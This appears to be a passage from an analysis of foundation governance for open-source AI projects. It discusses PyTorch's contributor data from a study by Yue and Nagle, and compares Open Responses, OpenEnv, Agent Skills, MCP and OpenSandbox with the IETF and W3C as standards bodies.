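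They argue that chip makers had the most to lose under Meta's control. A chip maker has to write code that fits PyTorch's internal workings, and Meta could have made that code useless by dropping support for the chip. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch uses its public commands, which are unlikely to change much. Shared governance therefore made the chip makers' investment safer but changed little for companies that build applications.

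The result could also be due to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which increased interest in AI just after the move. To check, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, Google's equivalent of PyTorch, which had no similar change in governance. Chip makers didn't increase their contributions to TensorFlow relative to other companies, so the AI boom alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The total effect was small. Meta's staff became more active during the private talks and then dropped back, which offset much of what the outside companies added. That matters because Meta had written about 71 per cent of all changes to PyTorch by 2024. A foundation can bring in new companies and still leave a project with hardly more work going into it, if the original owner loses interest. (Nagle's research lab gets money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the study.)

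If the four new projects follow the same pattern, the companies most likely to respond to foundation ownership are those whose products have to fit into the projects. A cloud company that adapts its virtual machines to OpenSandbox is in roughly the same position as the chip makers. The online shop only calls OpenSandbox's API, so it is more like an application developer and has little reason to contribute, whoever owns the project.

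Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Foster found that forks had contributors from a wider range of employers than the original projects, especially forks that started in a foundation. But people create a fork because they are unhappy with the owner, whereas Anthropic and the other three contributors gave up their projects voluntarily. OpenSearch is closer to their situation, because Amazon ran it for three years before giving it to the Linux Foundation in 2024. By then, according to OpenSearch, 42 per cent of its repositories had a maintainer from outside Amazon. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary* reports that downloads have risen 78 per cent since the move, but this doesn't show that the project has become more neutral.

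PyTorch shows that a late move to shared governance can work, at least when there's no rival project to merge with. It had been public for more than five years when Meta gave it up, and the chip makers still joined. Surtani advises setting up shared governance early, citing the painful merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, and his warning applies more to Agent Skills than to PyTorch. So many products already read the Agent Skills format that the longer the maintainers leave a gap in the specification, the harder it will be to close without breaking something.

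### Open Responses and OpenEnv

The Decoder's prediction that Open Responses would favour OpenAI holds even under perfectly fair governance. A program written for OpenAI's API needs few changes to work with Open Responses, while one written for Anthropic's or Google's needs many, and a new owner can't remove that advantage.

The head start could also hurt OpenAI, because its customers can leave most easily if other providers accept the format. The shop could move its harness from OpenAI to a cheaper model by changing a few settings, whereas a company that uses Anthropic's Messages API would have to rewrite its requests first. Whether the format helps OpenAI overall depends on how many customers it gains and loses this way, and nobody has published figures on that.

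The foundation could make a difference, though, to who controls future versions of the standard. For example, the standard still has no field for the encrypted value in Gemini's function calls. Adding one would help Google's customers and have almost no downside for OpenAI, so it would be an easy first test of the committee. A harder test would be a change that most providers wanted but that broke compatibility with OpenAI's own API.

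A standard can also split into different versions without anyone taking it over. In OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Mark Collier, a supporter of foundations, recalls this happening to OpenStack, a set of programs for running a cloud. He says companies added useful extensions that never made it back into the shared version, and that open conflict was rarely the cause of a split. Open Responses lets each provider add its own extensions, so it runs the same risk.

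OpenEnv raises the opposite question, because its committee of eleven organisations was in place before it joined the foundation. Hugging Face wrote in June that OpenEnv "will need to be owned by all the major stakeholders", but announced in the same post that the code was now in its own GitHub account. Hugging Face could therefore, in principle, have locked the others out, even though the committee could coordinate the work.

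Unlike PyTorch, which had a neutral owner but a single company approving changes, OpenEnv had several companies making decisions but a single company holding the account. The foundation can provide the neutral ownership OpenEnv lacked by taking over the name and repository and making the committee's rules binding. The October announcement mentions none of these steps. Until they happen, the move has mainly added publicity and a place in the foundation's list, since most of the companies that might have worried about Hugging Face's control were already on the committee.

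### The IETF and W3C as alternatives

The contributors could have taken at least some of this work to a formal standards body. The IETF charges no membership fees, people take part as individuals, and working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) charges its member organisations, but it expects evidence that independent developers can implement a standard before approving it. Yue and Nagle compare PyTorch's shared governance to the IETF's committees. MCP is much further from that model, because its Lead Maintainers have a permanent veto, which no company's employees have at the IETF.

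Formal bodies aren't free of corporate influence either. Large companies can send more engineers to more meetings, and employers can still influence engineers who take part as individuals. The formal process also often takes years, whereas MCP's maintainers replaced the November 2025 version after eight months and removed the step that used to start every connection. A formal body might have protected users from such a disruptive change, but it might also have taken much longer to remove sessions.

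A project can use both a foundation and a standards body. MCP's authorisation rules include RFC 8707, an IETF standard that lets a program specify which service an access token is for. Agent Skills and Open Responses are mostly written rules, so either could go to a standards body once its contents have settled. OpenEnv and OpenSandbox are less suitable because they need bug fixes and new releases, and neither the IETF nor W3C does that work for its standards.
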